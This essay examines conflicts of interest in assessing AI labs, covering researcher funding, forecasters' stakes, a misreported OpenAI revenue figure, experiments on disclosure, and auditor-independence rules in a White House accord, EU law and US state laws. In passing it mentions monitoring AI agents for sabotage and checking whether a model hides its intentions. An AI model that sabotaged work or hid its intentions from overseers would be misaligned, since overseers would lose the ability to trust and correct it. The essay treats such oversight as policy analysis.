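In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues, suggests that these ties were growing. It found that industry's presence in language processing research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022.

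Neither count shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence, because many researchers have tested similar drugs with and without company funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies sponsored by drug and device companies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. The figure may not carry over to AI, where much academic work doesn't judge a particular company's product. A lab's money might have more influence on which questions academics ask, especially if they need its models or computing power.

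### Who gains from alarm or dismissal?

Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they can gain from bad news about AI companies. Jim Chanos, one of the best known, said in June that no reasonable business assumptions could justify SpaceX's valuation within five years, according to 杨. Short sellers have a reason to exaggerate a company's problems, but they also lose money if the price keeps rising, which gives them more reason to be right than a columnist who has nothing invested.

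Other critics sell their opinions. On the day SpaceX listed, CFRA, which sells research to investors, published the first "sell" rating on the company from a major firm. The Motley Fool, which sells share tips to small investors, described the offering as one of the greatest fleecings of such investors in history. Both may have been sincere, but firms that depend on subscriptions benefit from attention, and an early "sell" rating or a dramatic warning attracts more of it than a neutral report.

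Rival companies have an interest in criticising one another. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started xAI, sued to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo its conversion to a for-profit business. O'Brien reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Musk had a commercial interest in weakening a competitor, but that finding does not show that his complaints were wrong.

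People who warn about AI risk can also benefit if others believe them. Many of the people who joined Brundage in recommending safety audits work at organisations that could sell such audits, and some donors who fund evaluators already believe that AI could be catastrophic. Labs also have reasons to sound worried. Mills reported in her September 2026 article *Scoop* that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "existential risk" to humanity. A company can protect itself from lawsuits by listing every serious risk in its prospectus, and such a warning may also make its technology sound powerful.

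Commentators can also benefit from dismissing AI. One known for scepticism may lose readers and some credibility by admitting that the technology works better than expected. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and early investor in Anthropic, predicted major advances by AI in mathematics. Gary Marcus, who writes a newsletter critical of current AI methods, called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. The investor was right in this case, but one prediction is weak evidence of whose judgement is better in general.

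These incentives are harder to see than an underwriting fee. A bank must disclose that it helped sell a company's shares, but no rule requires a writer to disclose that alarming or dismissive articles bring in more subscribers.

### Did people with a stake make worse forecasts?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected too little progress, and the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most. If a financial stake were the main source of error, the company leaders' forecasts should have been among the worst.

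| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
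| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 (computer-checked proof) |

The people with the most to gain from optimism made the most optimistic forecasts, much as affiliated stock analysts did. Unlike the analysts' forecasts, theirs came to look accurate because AI progressed so fast. Lab leaders probably also had better information, since they had seen models that outsiders had not. They could also help their predictions come true by spending more on research.

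The scoring is much weaker evidence than the size of the groups suggests. All the forecasts cover one period of fast progress, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have done well. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same leaders would have been the worst forecasters. Todd is also rather generous to them. He writes that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months, which at the upper end is three times as long as the leaders predicted.

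Todd has a stake of his own. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, and in March 2025 he argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. A finding that most people expected too little from AI supports that argument, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he also published his own mistakes. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and his forecast for AI revenue may turn out much too high.

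*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly becomes dangerous, came from writers who had an interest in raising alarm. Todd cites their own estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast overall, but its revenue forecast was far too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

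Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives forecasters more credit than Todd does. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch described the forecast for OSWorld, a test of computer use, as fairly close, but a later correction to the actual score doubled the error to nearly 13 points. All three forecasts were too low, as Todd would expect, but two of the errors were much smaller than those in his examples.

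A good record on capabilities doesn't make company leaders reliable on safety. They gain if people think their models are powerful, and also if people think they are under control. Todd's scoring tests only claims about capabilities, which benchmarks and sales figures can confirm within a year or two.

### How commentators repeated a wrong revenue figure

Sales figures can mislead as well. On 29 September 2026 Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, was nearing $70 billion. She cited unnamed sources familiar with OpenAI's finances, but the article did not explain how they had counted sales. Other news outlets repeated the figure, and Oracle's shares rose by as much as 8.2% on the news, according to 杨.

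Nine days later the Financial Times reported that the figure was close to $50 billion. Axios published a correction the same day, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, in which Mills (2026) traced the difference to how the labs count sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method.

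It is still unclear who produced it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collected four accounts that don't fully agree:

- The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.
- Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event.
- A source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI.
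- The Information attributed it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that annualised revenue had grown 70% in three months.

Given the last account, someone may also have mistakenly applied three months' growth to a revenue figure that already included half of that growth. News outlets had reported that revenue passed $40 billion in mid-August, and adding 70% to that gives Wheatley's figure of $68 billion. None of the four accounts confirms that this happened.

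Ties to OpenAI don't explain the error well. Axios, which receives money from OpenAI for local newsrooms, published the flattering figure but also corrected it prominently. The Financial Times, which licenses its articles to OpenAI, was first to report the less flattering story. Both relied on unnamed people for numbers that outsiders couldn't check, because OpenAI is private and does not publish audited accounts.

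Careful forecasters have the same problem. Todd's figure of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July probably combines revenue counted in two different ways. If cloud companies kept $10 billion of Anthropic's total, for example, the combined figure would have been about $90 billion by OpenAI's method. That would have matched the superforecasters' forecast for December five months early, but not exceeded it.

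Anthropic must now publish regular accounts as a listed company, so commentators will depend less on leaks about its revenue. They still rely on leaks for OpenAI's revenue. The day after the correction, Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI had given that forecast to investors while it was trying to raise money from them.

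## Does disclosing a conflict protect the reader?

Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. For example, Regulation Analyst Certification requires it of US stock analysts, and METR promises to disclose conflicts it can't avoid.

Disclosure could help in two ways. Readers who know that a lab paid for a report can trust it less, and advisers who would have to reveal a conflict may avoid having one. In experiments, readers have mostly been bad at judging how much less to trust the advice, and disclosure has sometimes made the advice itself worse. But disclosure does seem to discourage people from taking on conflicts that they are free to refuse.

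Readers can't easily adjust for a disclosed conflict because the disclosure doesn't show how far the conflict has moved the judgement. If an evaluator with a $500,000 contract from a lab rates a model's risk as low, a reader who knows about the contract still can't tell whether the risk is actually low, medium or high.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely, one at a time, and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, they wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator. The estimator then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote down an estimate.

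Estimators earned $5 if they were within 50 cents of the true value, and less for larger errors, down to nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had no conflict. The others earned more the further the estimator's estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers were not told about the conflict. The other half saw a note in large, bold type, just below the suggested value, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator's estimate was.

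Advisers also earned a bonus for giving the experimenter their honest private estimate, so the researchers could see how much they were exaggerating.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
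| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who saw the disclosure moved about $2.50 further from the suggestion than those who did not, too little to offset the increase. They made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more. The increase in errors is statistically significant, but the changes in pay are borderline, and the $2.50 difference could be due to chance.

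The jars held $18.16 on average. The average guess of estimators who saw the warning was almost exactly right, but their individual guesses were further off than those of estimators who saw no warning. This happened partly because most people underestimated the coins. An inflated suggestion could therefore be close to the true value by accident, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it would move away from the right answer. For this reason, the researchers also measured errors against the estimates of advisers who had no conflict. By that measure, disclosure still raised the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

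They ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses from detailed information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to handwrite a disclosure suggested $255,394. Later researchers confirmed that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more in this task, but found that it has little or no effect on the people receiving the advice.

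### Why the warning backfired

Cain and colleagues explain the advisers' behaviour partly by "moral licensing". Most advisers feel some duty to be honest, but misleading someone feels fairer once that person has been warned about the conflict. Advisers may also exaggerate deliberately, to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice.

Estimators discounted too little. People find it hard to ignore a number they have just seen, even when they know it is unreliable. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States. Each student first saw a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million; the true figure was 281 million. Some students also read a warning that whoever supplied the number wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the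 warnings made no significant difference.

Researchers disagree about moral licensing. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that disclosure did not make advisers deceive more often or consider deception more acceptable. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm in their role was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves.

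In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the encouraging results on disclosure apply to professions such as medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI evaluator who is too lenient probably believes the report is fair, so readers will rarely get such a clear signal.

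### When advisers can refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can turn down a conflict of interest, which those in the coin-jar experiment could not do. Advisers learned how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they estimated the number of filled dots to within ten.

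In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high, and disclosure backfired again. It raised the average advice from 29 dots too high to 92, and the average estimate from 14 too high to 100.

In the second, advisers could choose between $5 for an accurate estimate and $10 for one that was at least 100 dots too high. The conflicted deal was chosen by 63% of advisers when their choice would stay secret and 33% when they would have to reveal it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of people who got the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflicted deal gave ethical reasons.

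A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 24% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. Voluntary disclosure may have worked well because the researchers told people whenever an adviser had chosen to reveal nothing. But a reader of an AI evaluation may not notice that a disclosure statement is missing.

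If these results carry over to AI, disclosure should help more with financial conflicts than with an evaluator's dependence on a lab for access. An evaluator can refuse a lab's shares or consulting work and still test its models, but it needs the lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model thoroughly. Dependence on access is therefore closer to the conflicts in the experiments where disclosure backfired.

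### How investors and doctors respond

The stock market offers a test with more money at stake. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts' recommendations from February 1994 to July 2001. Their working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, became a journal article in 2007. They treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming from institutions. For each group, they measured whether buyers or sellers started more of the trades on the day of a recommendation and the next day, compared with what was normal for that share.

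Large traders treated each rating as if it were one step lower. They bought after a "strong buy", did little after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". When the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares, they did not buy even after a "strong buy". Small traders took the ratings literally and bought just as eagerly when the analyst had that conflict.

Over a year, a portfolio built by taking affiliated analysts' ratings literally did 17.8% worse than the market, and one built the same way from unaffiliated analysts' ratings did 4.5% worse.

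Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that even if small traders didn't know which analysts were affiliated, they should have allowed for the optimism of analysts in general, since about 95% of all ratings were neutral or positive. Small traders also showed no unusual reaction to recommendations from brokers that never underwrote anything, whose independence was easy to see.

These trades took place before US rules required analysts to disclose conflicts prominently. Small investors could have looked up the facts, but their trades don't show how they would have reacted to a warning on the first page. Trade size is also only a rough guide to who was trading, because an institution can split a large order into small ones.

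Doctors, who have more training in reading research, sometimes react strongly to declared funding. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the New England Journal of Medicine's blog, describes a study in which Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 internists (specialists in adult medicine) summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trials were and what the summaries revealed about funding. The doctors were more sceptical of trials that a drug company had funded, even the rigorous ones. Such scepticism protects doctors from biased trials but can also lead them to ignore good evidence.

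In other experiments, readers have reacted less to disclosure. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), declared industry funding did not change how reliable Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial was. Psychiatrists who had received visits or money from drug companies found the trial more credible than those who had not. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) found no evidence that disclosure in the abstract had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

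### What AI evaluation reports disclose

Reports on AI evaluations have seldom disclosed much that would help readers decide how far to discount them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on frontier models from October 2023 to February 2025, by developers and outside evaluators. It scored each report on nine topics, giving 0 points if the report didn't cover the topic, 1 if it covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it comprehensively. The scores measured only disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation, so a report could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

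| Information | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| Auditors' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Access to the model, computing resources and time | 7 of 20 |
| Auditors' background, such as their track record | 3 of 20 |
| How auditors were chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 of 20 |

The three reports in the last row all came from AI developers, and even these mostly described contracts with people hired to provide a human score for comparison, not with the evaluators. The seven reports by Apollo, METR and government institutes scored zero on this topic, although readers rely on outside evaluators because they are supposed to be independent.

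These counts are nearly two years old and cover few reports. Some evaluators have since disclosed more, including METR in its 2026 report on four labs and Transluce in its funding policy. The gap existed partly because few rules called for disclosure. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, eight required or recommended disclosing this kind of information, and only two did so for evaluators' access and resources.

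The researchers also interviewed ten experts, who said that policymakers often lack the time and technical knowledge to read evaluation reports closely. Policymakers are therefore unlikely to see a disclosure in an appendix.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

The disclosure "The evaluator has received support from the lab" is almost useless to a reader. A better one would include the amount, its share of the evaluator's income, and any future work the lab could award or withhold. It would also list what the evaluator could not test, who could change the text, and which findings these limits might affect.

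Medical journals already ask for some of this. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting medical trials, asks authors to declare their conflicts and describe any steps they took to keep those conflicts from influencing the trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting.

Readers may take a disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more, but its wording can matter too. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser also said that the law required the disclosure.

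Here is an invented example, which would appear next to the report's main finding:

> Northfield Testing assessed whether Lab A's new model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, and rated the risk low. Lab A paid $300,000 for the work, 15% of Northfield's income this year. The fee did not depend on the result. In March, Lab A will decide whether to give Northfield another contract, worth about $600,000. Northfield tested the model for 12 days. Lab A refused to provide a version without safeguards, so the "low" rating applies only while the safeguards work. Lab A read a draft and requested five changes. Northfield corrected two factual errors, removed one confidential detail and rejected two requests to soften its conclusions. Lab A could not block publication. Two of the nine testers used to work at Lab A. One of them still owns shares in it and did not score any results. A university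 team with no funding from Lab A rescored 80 randomly chosen tests and disagreed with Northfield on three. Northfield's professional body requires this statement.

A reader still can't calculate how much to discount the "low" rating. The university team's check helps more with that than the details of the fee do, because it tests whether Northfield scored the results fairly. But it can't reveal tests that Northfield chose not to run. The sentence about shares might do the most good before it is published, because Northfield might choose a tester who owned no shares in the lab if it knew it would have to disclose them.

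## What independence do current AI audit rules require?

Most current rules let a lab choose and pay its own assessor, and few limit the assessor's other ties to the lab. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six US companies promised to bring in independent auditors or evaluators, but the Accord doesn't define independence and isn't legally binding. California requires labs to report how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code of practice for AI calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions. EU law is much stricter about audits of large online platforms, though the company still pays the auditor.

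### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also check them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

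The outside auditor only has to check that a lab's controls work as designed. A control can pass that check and still be too weak. Suppose a lab decides to review 1% of its AI agents' activity for signs of sabotage. An auditor could confirm that the lab reviews 1% without considering whether it should review 20%. Auditors may raise that question, but the Accord doesn't require them to.

The board committee resembles the committees of independent directors that hire auditors under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. However, the Accord makes the committee responsible for overseeing the auditor but does not clearly let it choose one. Independent directors may also have limited power. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can replace the board.

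Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that no one announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves room for later legislation, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the passage: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". For now, Duball reports, Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

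A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. US law forbids companies from deceiving consumers or investors, so a listed company that claimed to have an independent auditor but had none could be sued. It would be much harder to win a case against a company whose auditor was too friendly, because the Accord doesn't define "independent".

#### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet.

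The companies are therefore due to hire auditors up to a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will presumably use. An auditor hired early could point out weak standards before they take effect. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be reviewing their own work, and one who objects too strongly may not get the job. Stan also notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every published date before any auditing had been done.

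The wording is looser than in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes a commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The statement uses the word "independent" for the board committee but not for the auditor. The omission may only be shorthand, since the statement was about carrying out the Accord. "Monitor model safety" could also mean either more or less than checking controls.

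A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees all this. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and helps to run its working group on the Accord. He chaired the SEC when it relaxed some of its auditor independence rules in 2020.

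### Critics who sell audits

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a lab, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, then agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed.

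Avani Desai makes a similar appeal from the audit business in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). The article argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses.

Both have something to gain, since strict entry requirements would bring work to firms that already meet them. But anyone can read the two-page Accord and confirm that the definitions are missing. Their interest matters more for the remedy, because requiring formal accreditation would suit established audit firms but could exclude a small non-profit that knows far more about how models misbehave. Desai acknowledges that the work needs both kinds of expertise and recommends accreditation only "where appropriate".

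The choice of assessor also determines which professional rules apply. A US accountant who formally attests to a company's controls must be independent of that company under the profession's own standards, even where the Accord does not require it. A research group that tests the same controls has no equivalent obligation unless it accepts one by contract or adopts its own policy. Because the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", a lab can choose an assessor with detailed independence rules or one with almost none.

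### Whom the labs have chosen

At least two of the six companies have named outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) cited the Accord and announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

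Anthropic wrote its own test of independence. Evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. This is clearer than anything in the Accord, but some of Anthropic's choices show how much depends on interpretation:

- METR uses labs' free tokens. Whether that amounts to operational dependence depends on how easily it could replace them.
- Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, but it still earns more if customers trust Claude.
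- Google and Amazon have invested in both Hugging Face and Anthropic. A rule against evaluators owning equity does not cover investors that they share with the lab.

A test based on dependence tends to favour large firms, because they can have a valuable relationship with a lab without depending on it for survival. But the person who manages the Anthropic account at Accenture may depend heavily on that relationship.

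OpenAI presents the work of its four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. The work doesn't exactly match the Accord, whose controls cover biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. A second METR project, which would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, may be closest to what the Accord describes, but OpenAI and METR had reached only a preliminary agreement on it by late November.

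OpenAI selected the training run for METR's first project, and METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. This partly resembles financial auditing, where clients often negotiate the scope of voluntary checks but cannot negotiate the scope of the yearly audit required by law. In that audit, an auditor who is denied important records must qualify the opinion or refuse to give one.

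It is also unclear whether these groups count as the "external auditor" required by 31 December. METR asked people not to call its early work for labs an audit, and the December statement dropped the word "evaluator". If the White House accepts these groups as auditors, Anthropic and OpenAI had already largely met the requirement when the White House set it.

### Standards that evaluators and labs write themselves

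Because the Accord contains so little on independence, evaluators' own standards matter more. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It is voluntary, so a lab can hire an evaluator who doesn't follow it.

Evaluators know better than most officials which contract terms cause trouble, but they have reason to avoid rules they would fail. The ties that Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 misses are common in a small field. A strict rule on donors' shareholdings, for example, could be expensive for Transluce, which relies heavily on donations from lab employees.

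Labs are writing standards too. Constantin reported that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors a week before the Accord. Mascellino reports that the Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If those include standards for auditors, the companies will decide how independent their own auditors must be.

### The EU code of practice

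The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, labs must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. There are two exceptions. A lab can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already shown to be safe. A lab can also skip it if an early search failed to find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

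The second exception is understandable, because there are few specialists and most are busy. But a lab can influence whether anyone applies. Low fees, a short testing period or a contract that bans publication would all deter good evaluators. A lab without an outside evaluator must explain why to the EU's AI Office. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it makes that decision itself.

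To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. None of these qualifications concerns fees, shares or consulting work. A lab that appoints an evaluator must explain its choice to the AI Office, but the explanation only has to cover these qualifications.

The code does more to protect evaluators who test models already on the market. Labs must give enough of them free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who follow the agreed rules. A lab can usually delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings. By contrast, the contracts OpenAI published in 2025 let an evaluator publish only with the company's written approval.

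Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on an evaluator chosen by the lab. Experts on the Act's scientific panel must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. This is the clearest case in current AI law of someone other than the lab choosing the assessor, but the power is for investigations, not routine audits. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

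### A stricter model from platform regulation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits check how a company handles illegal content, advertising and risks to the public, among other duties. They don't cover AI models as such, but Google and Meta already go through them for their largest services.

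Article 37 of the Act requires auditors to be "independent from" the company and not to have "any conflicts of interest with" it. They must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. They can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and their fee can't depend on the result.

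Suppose a firm finishes helping a lab design its defences against hacking in March 2026, and the lab wants the same firm to audit them in January 2027. If Article 37 applied, the firm would have to wait until the end of March 2027 and turn down related consulting work for a year after the audit. Under the Accord, it could start in January and keep selling advice throughout.

The audit report must include a declaration of the auditor's interests and an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it and can remove confidential information from the published version, but regulators get the full report. It therefore can't withhold a bad report, as it could under a contract that lets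 it withdraw before publication.

The company still chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Article 37 removes the temptation to go easy on the company to win consulting work, but auditors are still tempted to do so to win next year's audit. In Gujarat, pollution auditors could work with each plant for only three years, far less than the ten Article 37 allows, and they still reported false readings.

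Copying Article 37 for AI could also disqualify assessors who are hard to replace. Apollo Research says its current pilot at OpenAI builds on the two organisations' joint research. If that research counted as a related service within the previous 12 months, Apollo could not do the assessment. Online platforms can choose from several large audit firms, but perhaps only a handful of groups can tell whether a model is hiding its intentions.

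### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A lab could apparently comply by reporting that none were. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

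The law can still make a lab's own promises binding. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic put its ban on evaluators owning equity into its framework, for example, the state's attorney general could enforce it. But labs may prefer to promise less, and they can change their frameworks if they publish their reasons. The penalty is also small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which in September was running at about $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

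New York's RAISE Act does not require labs to hire independent auditors either. The act was signed in December 2025, later amended to resemble California's law, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

### The rules compared

| Issue | White House Accord | EU code of practice | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | California and New York laws |
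|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Binding, but for platforms and search engines | Binding (New York's from January 2027) |
| Outside assessment | Promised | Required, with two exceptions | Required every year | Not required |
| Payment | No rule | No specific rule, and the lab appoints the evaluator | Company pays, but the fee can't depend on the result | No rule |
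| Equity | No rule | No specific rule | General ban on conflicts of interest | No rule |
| Consulting work | No rule | No specific rule | No related services for 12 months before or after the audit | No rule |
| Cooling-off period for staff changing jobs | None | None | No specific period | None |
| Disclosure | No rule on conflicts | Lab explains its choice of evaluator to the AI Office | Auditor declares interests in the report | Lab reports how far outsiders were involved |
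| Right to publish | No rule | Protected for outside testers of released models, usually after at most 30 business days | Company must publish the report, with redactions | No rule |
| Enforcement | None announced | AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

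## Which safeguards could carry over to AI assessment?

The best evidence is for letting a third party choose the assessor and having a second assessor repeat some of the work, because both were part of the Gujarat pollution experiment. Both are hard to introduce while labs submit to assessment voluntarily. Standard contracts and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the lab have weaker evidence but could start within weeks. Changing who pays would not stop a lab from rewarding lenient evaluators with better access.

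Many of the proposals come from Brundage and colleagues, who borrow rules from finance, aviation and information security. They would allow exceptions where a rule would exclude too many of the field's few experts, but auditors would have to justify each one and disclose it prominently.

### Consulting and other business with labs

A firewall between the people who assess a lab and the people who sell it advice or software could keep those sales from influencing the assessment. The evidence from the twelve settlement banks is encouraging, although fines and bad publicity may explain part of the change.

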